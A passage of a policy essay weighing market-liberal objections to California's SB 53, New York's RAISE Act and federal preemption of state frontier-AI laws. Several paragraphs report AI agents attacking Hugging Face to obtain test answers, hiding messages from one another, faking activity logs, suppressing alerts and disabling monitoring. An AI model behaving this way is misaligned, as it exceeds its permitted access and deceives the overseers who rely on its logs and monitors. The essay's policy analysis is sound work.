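Three and a half months after Salib wrote, Newsom signed a law on catastrophic AI risk with no reasonableness standard. Critics of vagueness had held out against SB 1047 and RAISE because of that standard. Although the new law came from a state rather than Congress, it undercut the claim that they had nothing better to hope for. Salib could answer that the law is also weaker, since it forbids no release that a developer's own framework allows. Whether the critics were right to hold out therefore depends on whether the standard was worth having.

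The charge that the objections were "fully general" is also too broad. Reason used the objection to discretion against RAISE and still approved of SB 53, so the objection does not rule out every law. SB 53 also has vague terms, such as a "foreseeable and material" risk, but they mostly determine what a company must describe or report, and vagueness does less damage there than in a release ban. A company that is unsure what to report can disclose a little more than the law requires, usually at a small cost. To be equally cautious under a ban, it would have to hold back the model, which could cost it most of a year's revenue.

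California's SB 53 avoids the "unreasonable risk" standard by letting each developer write its own rule. A company knows what its own framework says, and a judge only has to compare the company's conduct with the text, without deciding which safety techniques work. This answers Frazier's worries about notice and judges fairly well. But a company with a poor framework breaks no law by following it, and RAISE's standard was meant to cover that case. Salib's remark that companies choose their own precautions describes SB 53 better than the bill he was defending.

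A narrower version of his charge is harder to answer. Reason disliked RAISE because officials would decide which risks were unreasonable, and it liked SB 53 partly because that act avoids rigid technical requirements. But a legislature that wants to make companies behave safely must either specify what they have to do, which may make the requirement rigid, or leave that to the discretion of officials and courts. Someone who rejects both rigid requirements and official discretion will reject every law that sets a level of safety, however well drafted, at least until experts agree on what the level should be.

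Reason can defend that position by arguing that discretion is most dangerous now and that a precise safety rule may become possible later. It wrote that the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behavior and that SB 53's reports should help lawmakers develop better rules. In 2026, the Cato Institute, another libertarian think tank, similarly contrasted an "ad hoc evaluation process" with a published list of requirements that would let a company distribute its model once it had met them. The contrast suggests that some market liberals could accept conditions on release if companies knew them in advance.

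Salib's best point is that if dangerous models arrive before experts agree on such a list, a state without a standard has no legal ground in its frontier AI law for stopping a reckless release. A standard would let officials act, but they might act against the wrong company or for bad reasons. Which error is worse depends mostly on how soon and how severe one expects the danger to be, and legal drafting can't settle that.

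### After New York dropped the standard

Hochul insisted on amendments for a reason much like Frazier's. In her December 2025 memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Lobbying may have mattered as much as legal precision. Lapowsky reports in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that a political action committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had just begun attacking Alex Bores over the act, which he sponsored in the Assembly. One person who had seen the governor's changes believed the committee had scared her, though her spokesperson denied that campaign money influences her decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said her proposed rewrite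 went further than Tech:NYC, the local technology lobby, had asked.

The amendments still left officials with discretion, because they gave the Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, which the June bill had given to no agency. That change strengthens Reason's complaint that officials would take decisions away from the legislature. Frazier's complaint about notice applies less to this power, since companies can read what a regulation requires before anyone enforces it.

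R Street, TechFreedom and Chilson appear to have published no judgment on the amended RAISE Act, so it is unclear whether they came to accept it or still oppose it. Their letter suggests the amendments would not have satisfied them, since the act still puts duties on developers before anyone has misused a model. Chilson had also opposed SB 53, on which New York modeled its new article.

Two industry groups that had not signed the letter did respond when Hochul signed the bill in December. Tech:NYC (2025) called alignment with California "a positive step". The American Innovators Network, a startup lobby that had campaigned against the bill, thanked her for the amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* but said it was still concerned about a growing patchwork of state laws.

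## Whether disclosure duties are worth their cost

Neil Chilson opposed SB 53 even though it had no reasonableness standard and no ban on release. Shortly before the final vote in September 2025, he wrote in his newsletter, Out of Control, that the bill was "certainly" less onerous than SB 1047 because it left out the earlier bill's rules on how companies develop models, which he considered vague and impossible to comply with. But he thought that the risks were small, that the new requirements "won't reduce them much in any case", and that the costs exceeded the benefits for companies of every size.

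Chilson argued only the point about costs in detail, and he gave no figure for them. He listed ways the bill could go wrong and suggested remedies for most of them. He also wrote that lawmakers had time for "narrow fixes that preserve its transparency goals", so he was not asking them to abandon disclosure.

### The definition of risk and other people's modifications

Chilson wanted lawmakers to "fix the fundamental mischaracterization of risk" in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which he had criticized in an earlier post. The definition affects the cost of the whole act because most of the duties depend on it. It determines which risks a company must assess and summarize, and which false statements are illegal.

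The signed act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), excludes from the definition lawful activity by the federal government and model output that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere. It also does not treat a fall in a company's share price as property damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed these exemptions among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

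The definition still has an odd gap, because a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would fall outside the definition however much damage it did, unless the model also escaped someone's control. A critic who worries more about human misuse than about runaway models could fairly object that this gives priority to the wrong risk.

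The duty to publish a transparency report also applies to a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, and Chilson next objected that this could include versions modified by someone other than the developer. If a stranger downloaded and retrained an open model, the original developer might never find out, yet Chilson feared the state could fine it for not reporting. He proposed one sentence to rule this out, but the signed act does not contain it.

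The sentence was probably unnecessary. The duty falls on a developer that is "deploying" the modified version, which means making it available to a third party, and a company does not do that when a stranger builds and releases the version. The law is less clear when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own servers and offers it to the public from there. Even then, a large developer has some control, because it must explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

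### Whistleblowers, layoffs and lawsuits

Chilson's remaining fixes concerned the whistleblower rules, which he thought had escaped scrutiny. The table compares them with the signed act.

| Chilson's proposal | The signed act |
|---|---|
| Require initial evidence linking the employee's report to the dismissal before a court issues an emergency order | Requires "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation occurred |
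| Limit emergency orders to pay and reinstatement | Allows whatever relief the court finds "just and proper" |
| Discourage weak claims with a bond or by making losers pay costs | Lets winning employees recover legal fees; gives companies no equivalent |
| Allow a fast appeal against an emergency order | Keeps the order in force during any appeal |
| Protect reports and summaries from other litigants | No such protection |
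| Send reports to a board committee first | Officers and directors must see them every quarter |

He called the first group of rules a "layoff shield". Suppose a company plans to cut forty jobs, including that of a safety tester who reported a month earlier that the company had skipped a test its framework required. The tester can ask a court for an emergency order to keep the job. If the case goes to trial, the tester must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have cut the job anyway.

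The act lets a company dismiss a whistleblower for unrelated conduct while an emergency order is in force. But a budget layoff isn't based on the employee's conduct, so this exception may not cover it. Chilson was right that the rules give safety staff some bargaining power, but he went too far in suggesting that an employee could freeze a dismissal with "hardly any evidence". The court needs reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated, and a company cannot have retaliated against a report made after it decided on the dismissal.

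The whistleblower protections also cover few people and add little to existing law. Since 2018, California's Labor Code has allowed similar emergency orders, on the same showing of "reasonable cause," for employees in any industry who report violations of the law. SB 53 extends them to AI safety staff who report a serious danger that involves no violation. Before Chilson wrote, lawmakers had already restricted the new protections to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell reported that this excluded contractors, board members and thousands of other staff.

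Some early supporters of the bill, including the Signals Network, which represents tech industry whistleblowers, thought the narrowing went too far. But Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended it. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies, which also had trade secrets to guard. Gandhi, a safety advocate, had thus accepted a milder version of Chilson's concern.

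Winshell also wrote that, except for a predicted catastrophe, the act protects employees only after somebody has been hurt. The signed text is broader. It protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, for example by skipping a test. It also protects warnings of a "specific and substantial danger" before any harm occurs, but only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, which is a high bar.

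Chilson's second objection to the act's whistleblower provisions was that they would produce evidence for lawsuits. Large developers must set up an anonymous channel for safety reports and share both the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors every quarter. Anyone suing the company could use these records to argue that the board had known of a problem and failed to act. He expected companies to respond with defensive box-ticking.

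This is a real drawback, but directors who know they will have to answer for a warning are more likely to deal with it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was an open question what the company had known and when. Quarterly board records could help answer that question. Chilson's fix would have kept them from private litigants but let regulators see them under a court's protection, preserving most of their value for public enforcement.

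### Compelled speech

The trade association NetChoice raised a constitutional objection that would apply even to a modest disclosure law. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) told Governor Hochul that RAISE compelled speech about AI's potential harms. The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak.

Hedger relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. A California law on children's online safety required businesses to report how their services might harm children. The state argued that such disclosure duties did not regulate speech, but the court disagreed. Hedger saw the same problem in RAISE's requirement that companies describe how they would "reduce the risk of critical harm".

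New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so courts there need not follow the decision. The argument has more force against SB 53, which Hedger's letter did not discuss. Courts are usually lenient about laws that make sellers state plain facts about their products, such as a model's release date and supported languages. But a summary of catastrophic risks is closer to an opinion about the harm a product might do. A company that shared Chilson's low estimate of the risks would still have to publish its thresholds and safeguards for them.

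California could reply that SB 53 does not tell companies what to think. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. A company that honestly considers a risk remote could publish a framework explaining why.

Neither of the main market-liberal assessments of SB 53, Chilson's post and Reason Foundation's commentary, mentions the argument that disclosure duties unconstitutionally compel speech. No court appears to have ruled on whether SB 53 or RAISE does so.

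Market liberals also have a reason to be wary of the compelled-speech argument against disclosure duties. A duty to install a safeguard or withhold a dangerous model doesn't compel speech. If courts struck down disclosure duties but let rules on conduct stand, a state that wanted to regulate frontier AI would be pushed towards the type of law these analysts liked least.

### What the duties cost

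No official or independent estimate of the cost of SB 53 or RAISE seems to exist. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), which AEI published six months before Newsom signed SB 53, is the closest attempt to measure the cost of AI rules in general. It covers other rules, so its figures do not apply to SB 53, but it shows how such estimates are made and how unreliable they are.

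The usual way to estimate compliance costs is to multiply the hours a task takes by an hourly wage and the number of businesses affected. For a California privacy rule requiring risk assessments, economists working for the state talked to people in the industry and estimated 120 hours in the first year at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. Rinehart thought such figures were often too low. As an experiment, he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to estimate the hours as a compliance officer would. Claude's and Grok's estimates for the first year ranged from 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT's ranged from 90 to 250.

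One of his cases, a proposed federal rule, resembles the frontier AI laws. It would have required companies with very powerful models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380, and Claude 1,140, about four times ChatGPT's figure.

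Rinehart concluded that official estimates were probably too low across the board. The federal example doesn't support this, since one model's estimate was below the official figure and another's was close to it. The larger problem is that he had no record of the hours businesses actually spent, so nobody could tell which estimate was most accurate. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they could also agree with one another and all be wrong. He acknowledged that his estimates were "heroic" and offered them as a check on official guesses, which have a poor record too. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

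Asking the companies covered by SB 53 how many hours they have spent complying since January is now a better method than simulation, but none of them appears to have published a figure.

The paperwork may cost companies of this size little, because a developer can put the required information in the technical document it already publishes with a new model. *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalize what the company and its competitors already did. Anthropic also said that without such a law, companies might have a motive to put growth ahead of safety and openness. If so, the mandate's main benefit is to stop companies from dropping these practices later, which is hard to observe and even harder to value in dollars.

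Whether the law is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the disaster it might prevent. As a rough calculation, suppose that ten companies each spend $2 million a year on compliance, or $20 million in total. If the law could prevent only a $1 billion disaster, the smallest amount of damage that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, it would have to lower the yearly chance of that disaster by 2 percentage points to pay for itself. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000, would be enough.

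The cost estimates from Rinehart's models differ by a factor of four, so the reduction in risk needed to justify the law does too. People disagree by much more than that about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so Chilson's verdict depends mostly on his belief that the risks are small. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster were below 1 in 5,000, the law would not pay for itself by preventing one, even if it removed the danger completely.

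The calculation leaves out the costs that bothered Chilson most, such as lawsuits, delayed layoffs and managers' time. These could exceed the cost of the paperwork, but they would be the easiest to notice because they would leave court records and complaints from companies.

### What SB 53 brought out in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but there is little public evidence of how it is working. In August Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

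Published frameworks would not settle whether disclosure duties are worth their cost. The major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, so a framework that appeared in 2026 might have been published without the law. Officials also have not yet decided how much detail a framework should contain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report on carrying out the act, lists that question among the choices facing California. Dean Ball was one of the report's advisers.

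The public cannot count incident reports either, because the act exempts them from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized yearly summaries of them, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. No penalty under the act or lawsuit of the kind Chilson feared is publicly known, though a year is a short time for such cases to emerge.

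Reason Foundation's warning about empty filings is therefore untested. It wrote that companies might produce data that "checks the box" without improving anyone's understanding, unless the emergency office analyzed the data and shared the results. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes the related criticism that companies have to describe their safety work but not prove that it prevents harm. Both criticisms support Chilson's prediction that the duties would do little to reduce risk, although only he took this as a reason to oppose the act.

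The attack on Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting requirement. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack in July to obtain answers to a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

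The official was clearly right about three of the act's four types of incident, since nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The answer is less clear for the fourth type, a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. An outside investigation by the research group METR, published after the hearing, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The act excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. It is debatable whether the episode showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the act also requires. A developer in OpenAI's position could reasonably decide not to report it, and the state would struggle to prove that decision wrong.

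A later disclosure comes even closer to the fourth type. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using for internal work, not testing, had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the company also informed the state.

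The public learned about the July attack from OpenAI and from investigators the company chose to admit. SB 53 didn't compel any of these disclosures, partly because lawmakers had amended it to reduce the reporting burden. In September 2025, as one of their concessions to opponents, they narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. This spared companies many reports about minor events, but it also excluded a break-in by hundreds of agents acting on their own. The episode supports Chilson's prediction that the act would achieve little. It supports his conclusion less, because a broader definition of an incident would have fixed this particular failure with a modest amount of extra paperwork.

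Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's reporting duty plausibly would have applied, but that duty alone would not have prevented the attack.

A striking figure about OpenAI's safety record also came from outside SB 53. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The November suit alleged that the company had admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua's account of the complaint mentions no claim under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

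The older laws serve the state better in some respects. SB 53 allows larger fines, up to $1 million per violation, compared with only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, while under the older laws the state can also ask a court to order a company to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up the profits. SB 53's ban on false statements also covers only catastrophic risk and the company's own framework, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive business practices of any kind.

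If the attorney general's figures are correct, outsiders knew of about a third of these incidents. That supports the argument that disclosure should be required because outsiders lack information, but it also shows that SB 53, as written, provides little of that information.

### From disclosure to heavier rules

Many opponents of SB 53 worried more about what would follow it than about the act itself. In September 2025, AI companies saw the bill as the start of a slippery slope, Albergotti reported, and OpenAI had warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The requirement looked modest when Governor Ronald Reagan signed it, but it led to long legal battles that have delayed housing and much else.

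The comparison with CEQA leaves out a difference in who can sue. Private groups can sue under CEQA, and neighbors have used it to block building projects. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the only private right to sue it creates is for employees who suffer retaliation. Rivals and activists therefore can't use SB 53 to delay a model.

The legislature could still expand the act. Chilson predicted that California would next regulate large companies that customize other developers' models. Reason Foundation warned that if the reports turned into routine filings, the experiment might push legislators "toward heavier tools". Supporters of disclosure who fear stricter rules therefore have a reason to want the reports to be useful.

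Pressure to strengthen SB 53 came within a year of its signing, some of it from OpenAI. In August 2026, after the break-in, the company said the act should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed the act the year before, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In November, Newsom proposed binding safety standards and mandatory auditors.

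Opponents who predicted heavier rules have been partly right so far, although the proposals are not yet law. But the slippery-slope argument holds only if SB 53 made stricter rules more likely, and there is little evidence that it did. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, before the state had any disclosure law. The immediate cause of the 2026 proposals was an attack that alarmed officials and the company responsible, who would probably have wanted new rules even without SB 53.

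## Whether states or Congress should make the rules

An analyst could approve of every duty in a frontier AI law and still oppose the law because a state had passed it. Congress can preempt state laws, which means overriding them or barring states from legislating on a subject. Several market-liberal analysts wanted Congress to preempt state laws on frontier models, even mild ones.

Some had held this view since the fight over SB 1047. In *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued that only the federal government should regulate AI models themselves. From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal* announced a federal bill, which Ball helped draft, against state laws that amounted to bans on open research.

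### Thierer's case for preemption

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute made the fullest case for federal preemption. He testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee on September 18, 2025, eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53. In his written statement, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he urged Congress to preempt state rules on frontier labs and models before anything else.

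Thierer's first reason was that such rules reach beyond the state that makes them. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a rule made in Sacramento affects people who have no vote in California. He thought the burdens would outweigh any local benefit. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps the state, but he did not want Congress to wait for them.

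How much a state law affects the rest of the country depends on what it requires. The release ban in the June 2025 version of RAISE applied only in New York, but few companies would launch a model nationwide and leave out New York, so the ban would in effect have applied everywhere. A requirement to publish a safety framework also has effects outside the state, but mostly beneficial ones, because people elsewhere can read the framework for free. Thierer considered the costs that SB 53 might impose on other states but not this benefit.

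Thierer's second reason was the power of large states. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that states can't act as laboratories, each testing its own policy, when companies have to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. He cited the law professor Dan Burk, who pointed out in 1997, in writing about the internet, that a state preferring lighter regulation can't try it in that situation.

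This argument is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws, which Thierer also made. If every company follows the strictest state's law, it faces one standard, and the objection is to who chose it. Both complaints hold only if the states impose different kinds of requirements, so that obeying one law does not satisfy the others.

Third, Thierer said that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. He wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the safety of frontier models, with more authority and money from Congress if needed. His argument is a good reason not to let a state decide whether a model is safe to release. It is a weaker objection to SB 53, which leaves that decision to the developer and mainly has the state receive documents.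 It applies somewhat to incident reports, because an emergency office in Sacramento may not know that a federal agency is already tracking the hackers a report describes.

In the same testimony Thierer said Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules on AI safety, which might include "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules". He therefore objected to states writing disclosure laws, but not to disclosure itself. His openness to such rules also went beyond the letters R Street had signed against SB 1047 and RAISE, which rejected putting duties on developers before anyone had misused a model.

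But Thierer allowed for federal disclosure without demanding it or making preemption depend on it. He also left much to the states, including their general consumer protection and civil rights laws and control over the use of AI in policing, schools and elections.

### Frazier and Kolas

Kevin Frazier often wrote with Thierer on this subject. In Lawfare in May 2025, they called state bills on frontier models one of the two most troubling kinds of AI legislation, citing SB 1047 as their example. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) imagined that New York enacted RAISE and Illinois enacted a similar bill. Developers would then face separate reporting rules and regular outside audits, with costs that "quickly add up", especially for small labs and startups. The example was weak on small labs and startups, since RAISE covered only developers that had spent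 more than $100 million on training. New York's legislators also dropped the audits a week later.

Frazier and Thierer returned to the theme late in 2025 in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, which called for "a preemptive national standard". Most of their evidence concerned other kinds of law. They cited a forecast that Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination would eliminate over 30,000 jobs in the state and reduce its output by $5.5 billion, and an estimate that changing a privacy policy can cost an average startup $6,000 in legal fees. Neither figure helps much in judging SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its heavier duties.

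Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute applied the objection to both frontier laws. In the autumn of 2025, while Hochul was still deciding on RAISE, he wrote in *NY's AI laws won't work. We need a national framework* that RAISE and SB 53 both "meddle in regulatory activity best left for Congress". Both dealt with how companies prepare for and disclose risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and he thought policymakers with national security expertise should handle such questions.

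Kolas considered RAISE worse than SB 53. He complained that RAISE resembled SB 1047 much more than it did SB 53, and that Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for its vague mandates. Newsom's veto message in fact focused on the bill's use of size to decide which models to cover. Hochul's amendments therefore met one of Kolas's two objections to RAISE. The other applies to any state law on these weapons, including one that only requires companies to publish what they do about them.

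Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who opposed SB 53 mainly for its cost, also worried about spillover. He told Reason, the libertarian magazine, that a state policy is no longer an experiment "once the fumes escape the hood". He gave the example of a California privacy rule on automated decisions, which he said forced companies across the country to redesign their products.

### The evidence for a patchwork

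Peter Salib, the law professor who defended RAISE against Frazier, thought preemption was premature. In June 2025 no state had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so the first one could not conflict with any other. Later laws might conflict, but Salib expected legislators to find it easier to copy a good law than to write an incompatible one. If bad laws did multiply, he argued, Congress could override them then.

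He also doubted that Congress would put anything in their place. The Trump administration was openly hostile to AI safety regulation, and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In the meantime the country would have no law designed to prevent AI disasters. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, another reply to Frazier and Thierer, on the New York State Senate's site, similarly described the choice as one between state law and "essentially zero enduring federal AI law".

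Salib's prediction about copying has been fairly accurate so far. In September 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that the feared conflicts between state rules had not emerged, and that the few states considering rules for developers were mostly considering transparency. New York then rewrote RAISE to match SB 53. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that the new text directly copied many of California's provisions and most of its legislative findings. It also pointed to bills in Michigan and Utah that overlapped with SB 53. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments up to June 2026, found more generally that the strictest state proposals failed and that modest ones close to what companies already did became law.

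But copying was less natural than Salib made it sound. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer 2025) compared the frontier bills pending in three states in July 2025. Only New York's bill restricted releases, and only Michigan's required an outside audit. New York aligned its law with California's because Hochul insisted on it, and under another governor the two states might have had quite different laws. Illinois has since added an audit requirement that neither New York nor California has.

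The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the amended RAISE Act. It argued that even a law almost the same as California's means duplicate filings and slightly different oversight of the same risks, and called the result "a death by a thousand cuts".

Evidence that states copy one another's laws weakens the patchwork argument without disposing of it, because near-copies cost companies less than entirely different laws but still add some expense. As an invented example, suppose that complying with SB 53 costs a company $2 million a year, and that each near-copy in another state adds 5%, or $100,000, for extra filings and legal checks. Twenty near-copies would add $2 million, or 0.4% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If each of the twenty states instead required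 entirely different work costing $2 million, they would add $40 million, or 8% of revenue.

Incident reporting is one area where the two states' rules differ slightly. New York's deadline is usually shorter, so a developer that writes one report in time for New York and sends it to both states meets both deadlines. New York has in effect set a national rule, as Thierer said large states would, but with little extra burden on anyone.

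State legislators also prepared for a federal standard. RAISE lets New York accept a federal rule as equivalent to its own, so that companies can comply with state law by following the federal rule. California has a similar clause for incident reports. If a federal standard were adopted, these clauses would spare companies conflicts between state and federal law, but not conflicts between the laws of different states.

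### The case for leaving it to the states

Classical liberals have also long had an argument for letting states make the rules. If states try different rules, people can compare the results, and one legislature's mistake does not bind the whole country. In the dispute over AI, this argument came mostly from people outside the group that had fought SB 1047.

An article on the Fox News website made one version of the argument, praising "continuous experimentation and competition between states". It cited a Tennessee law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices and a Utah law requiring businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, made a related case in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*. He argued that AI is too big and moves too fast for one governing body, and that independent legislatures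 will think of things a single regulator would miss. Weinberg is not a libertarian analyst, and he wanted a federal minimum on existential, national security and cross-border risks, with states free to go further, whereas Thierer wanted a federal rule that states could not exceed.

The market-liberal Reason Foundation judged SB 53 by its contents and approved of it, so it evidently did not think a disclosure law should be rejected just because a state wrote it.

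Frontier laws fit the idea of states as laboratories less well than Tennessee's or Utah's laws do. They cover perhaps ten companies, which sell the same models in every state. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to tell whether SB 53 made Californians safer than Texans. Thierer was right about that, but states can still test procedures. After a few years, officials could check whether New York's shorter deadline produced better incident reports, or whether auditors in Illinois found problems that published frameworks had concealed.

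### The federal proposals

Congress first considered blocking state AI laws without replacing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing the ten-year moratorium that Salib had criticized. The moratorium exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology, but it would almost certainly have blocked SB 53 and RAISE, which single out AI developers. Frazier and Thierer defended the idea by pointing to the 1990s, when Congress limited state laws on telecommunications and internet taxes and left the market mostly free to develop. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A second attempt in Congress failed later that year.

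President Trump then issued an executive order in December. According to *Federal Push for Uniform AI Rules Collides with New York's Rewrite* (Plunkett, 2025), the order gave the Justice Department 30 days to form a task force on state AI laws and the Commerce Department 90 days to report on "onerous" ones. Phillips-Robins and Singer noted that a leaked draft had used SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard, though Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that the FCC had the authority to override state AI laws with one.

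On March 20, 2026, the White House released a framework asking Congress to legislate, which CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* calls a direct follow-up to the order. The framework covered child safety, copyright and free speech, among other topics, but not frontier disclosure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* largely welcomed it but pointed out this omission, and advised Congress to make frontier disclosure duties uniform across the country "sooner rather than later". Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Federal AI Policy Framework* was harsher, describing the plan as largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and RAISE "without substituting anything in return".

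In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the first serious proposal to replace the state laws. Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* set out the duties that would replace those in the state laws.

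*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a much stricter bill. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

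| Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal rules in their place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement of AI-specific laws for ten years | None | Frazier and Thierer |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenges to state laws | FCC to consider a disclosure standard | Plunkett |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption of laws that impose undue burdens | No frontier disclosure | Foundation for American Innovation |
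| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Three years of preemption | Disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection, independent verification | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Stan |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Override of some state laws | Power to block a model, but only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court | The Next Web |

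The proposals became stricter as officials grew more worried about what AI could do. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI dated the change in the White House's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace too many state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

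Preemption also had opponents on the right. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, which had opposed both SB 1047 and RAISE, wrote in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

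### What the analysts would accept in return

Ball had offered a similar bargain months before the Obernolte-Trahan draft. In October 2025, he proposed a federal statute in Hyperdimensional that would have permanently required frontier disclosure. It would also have barred states for three years from passing new laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure by AI developers. States could not have copied or extended SB 53 during that time, but their general laws and court-made negligence rules would still have applied to AI.

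He acknowledged a weakness in his own side's position. He wrote that preemption works best when lawmakers agree on the rule, and that they can hardly choose which state laws to override before they know what policy they want, so he kept the ban on state laws short and narrow. He called disclosure a modest concession in exchange for the ban. He also conceded that the country could muddle through with state laws if Congress did nothing, though he considered that an enormous risk.

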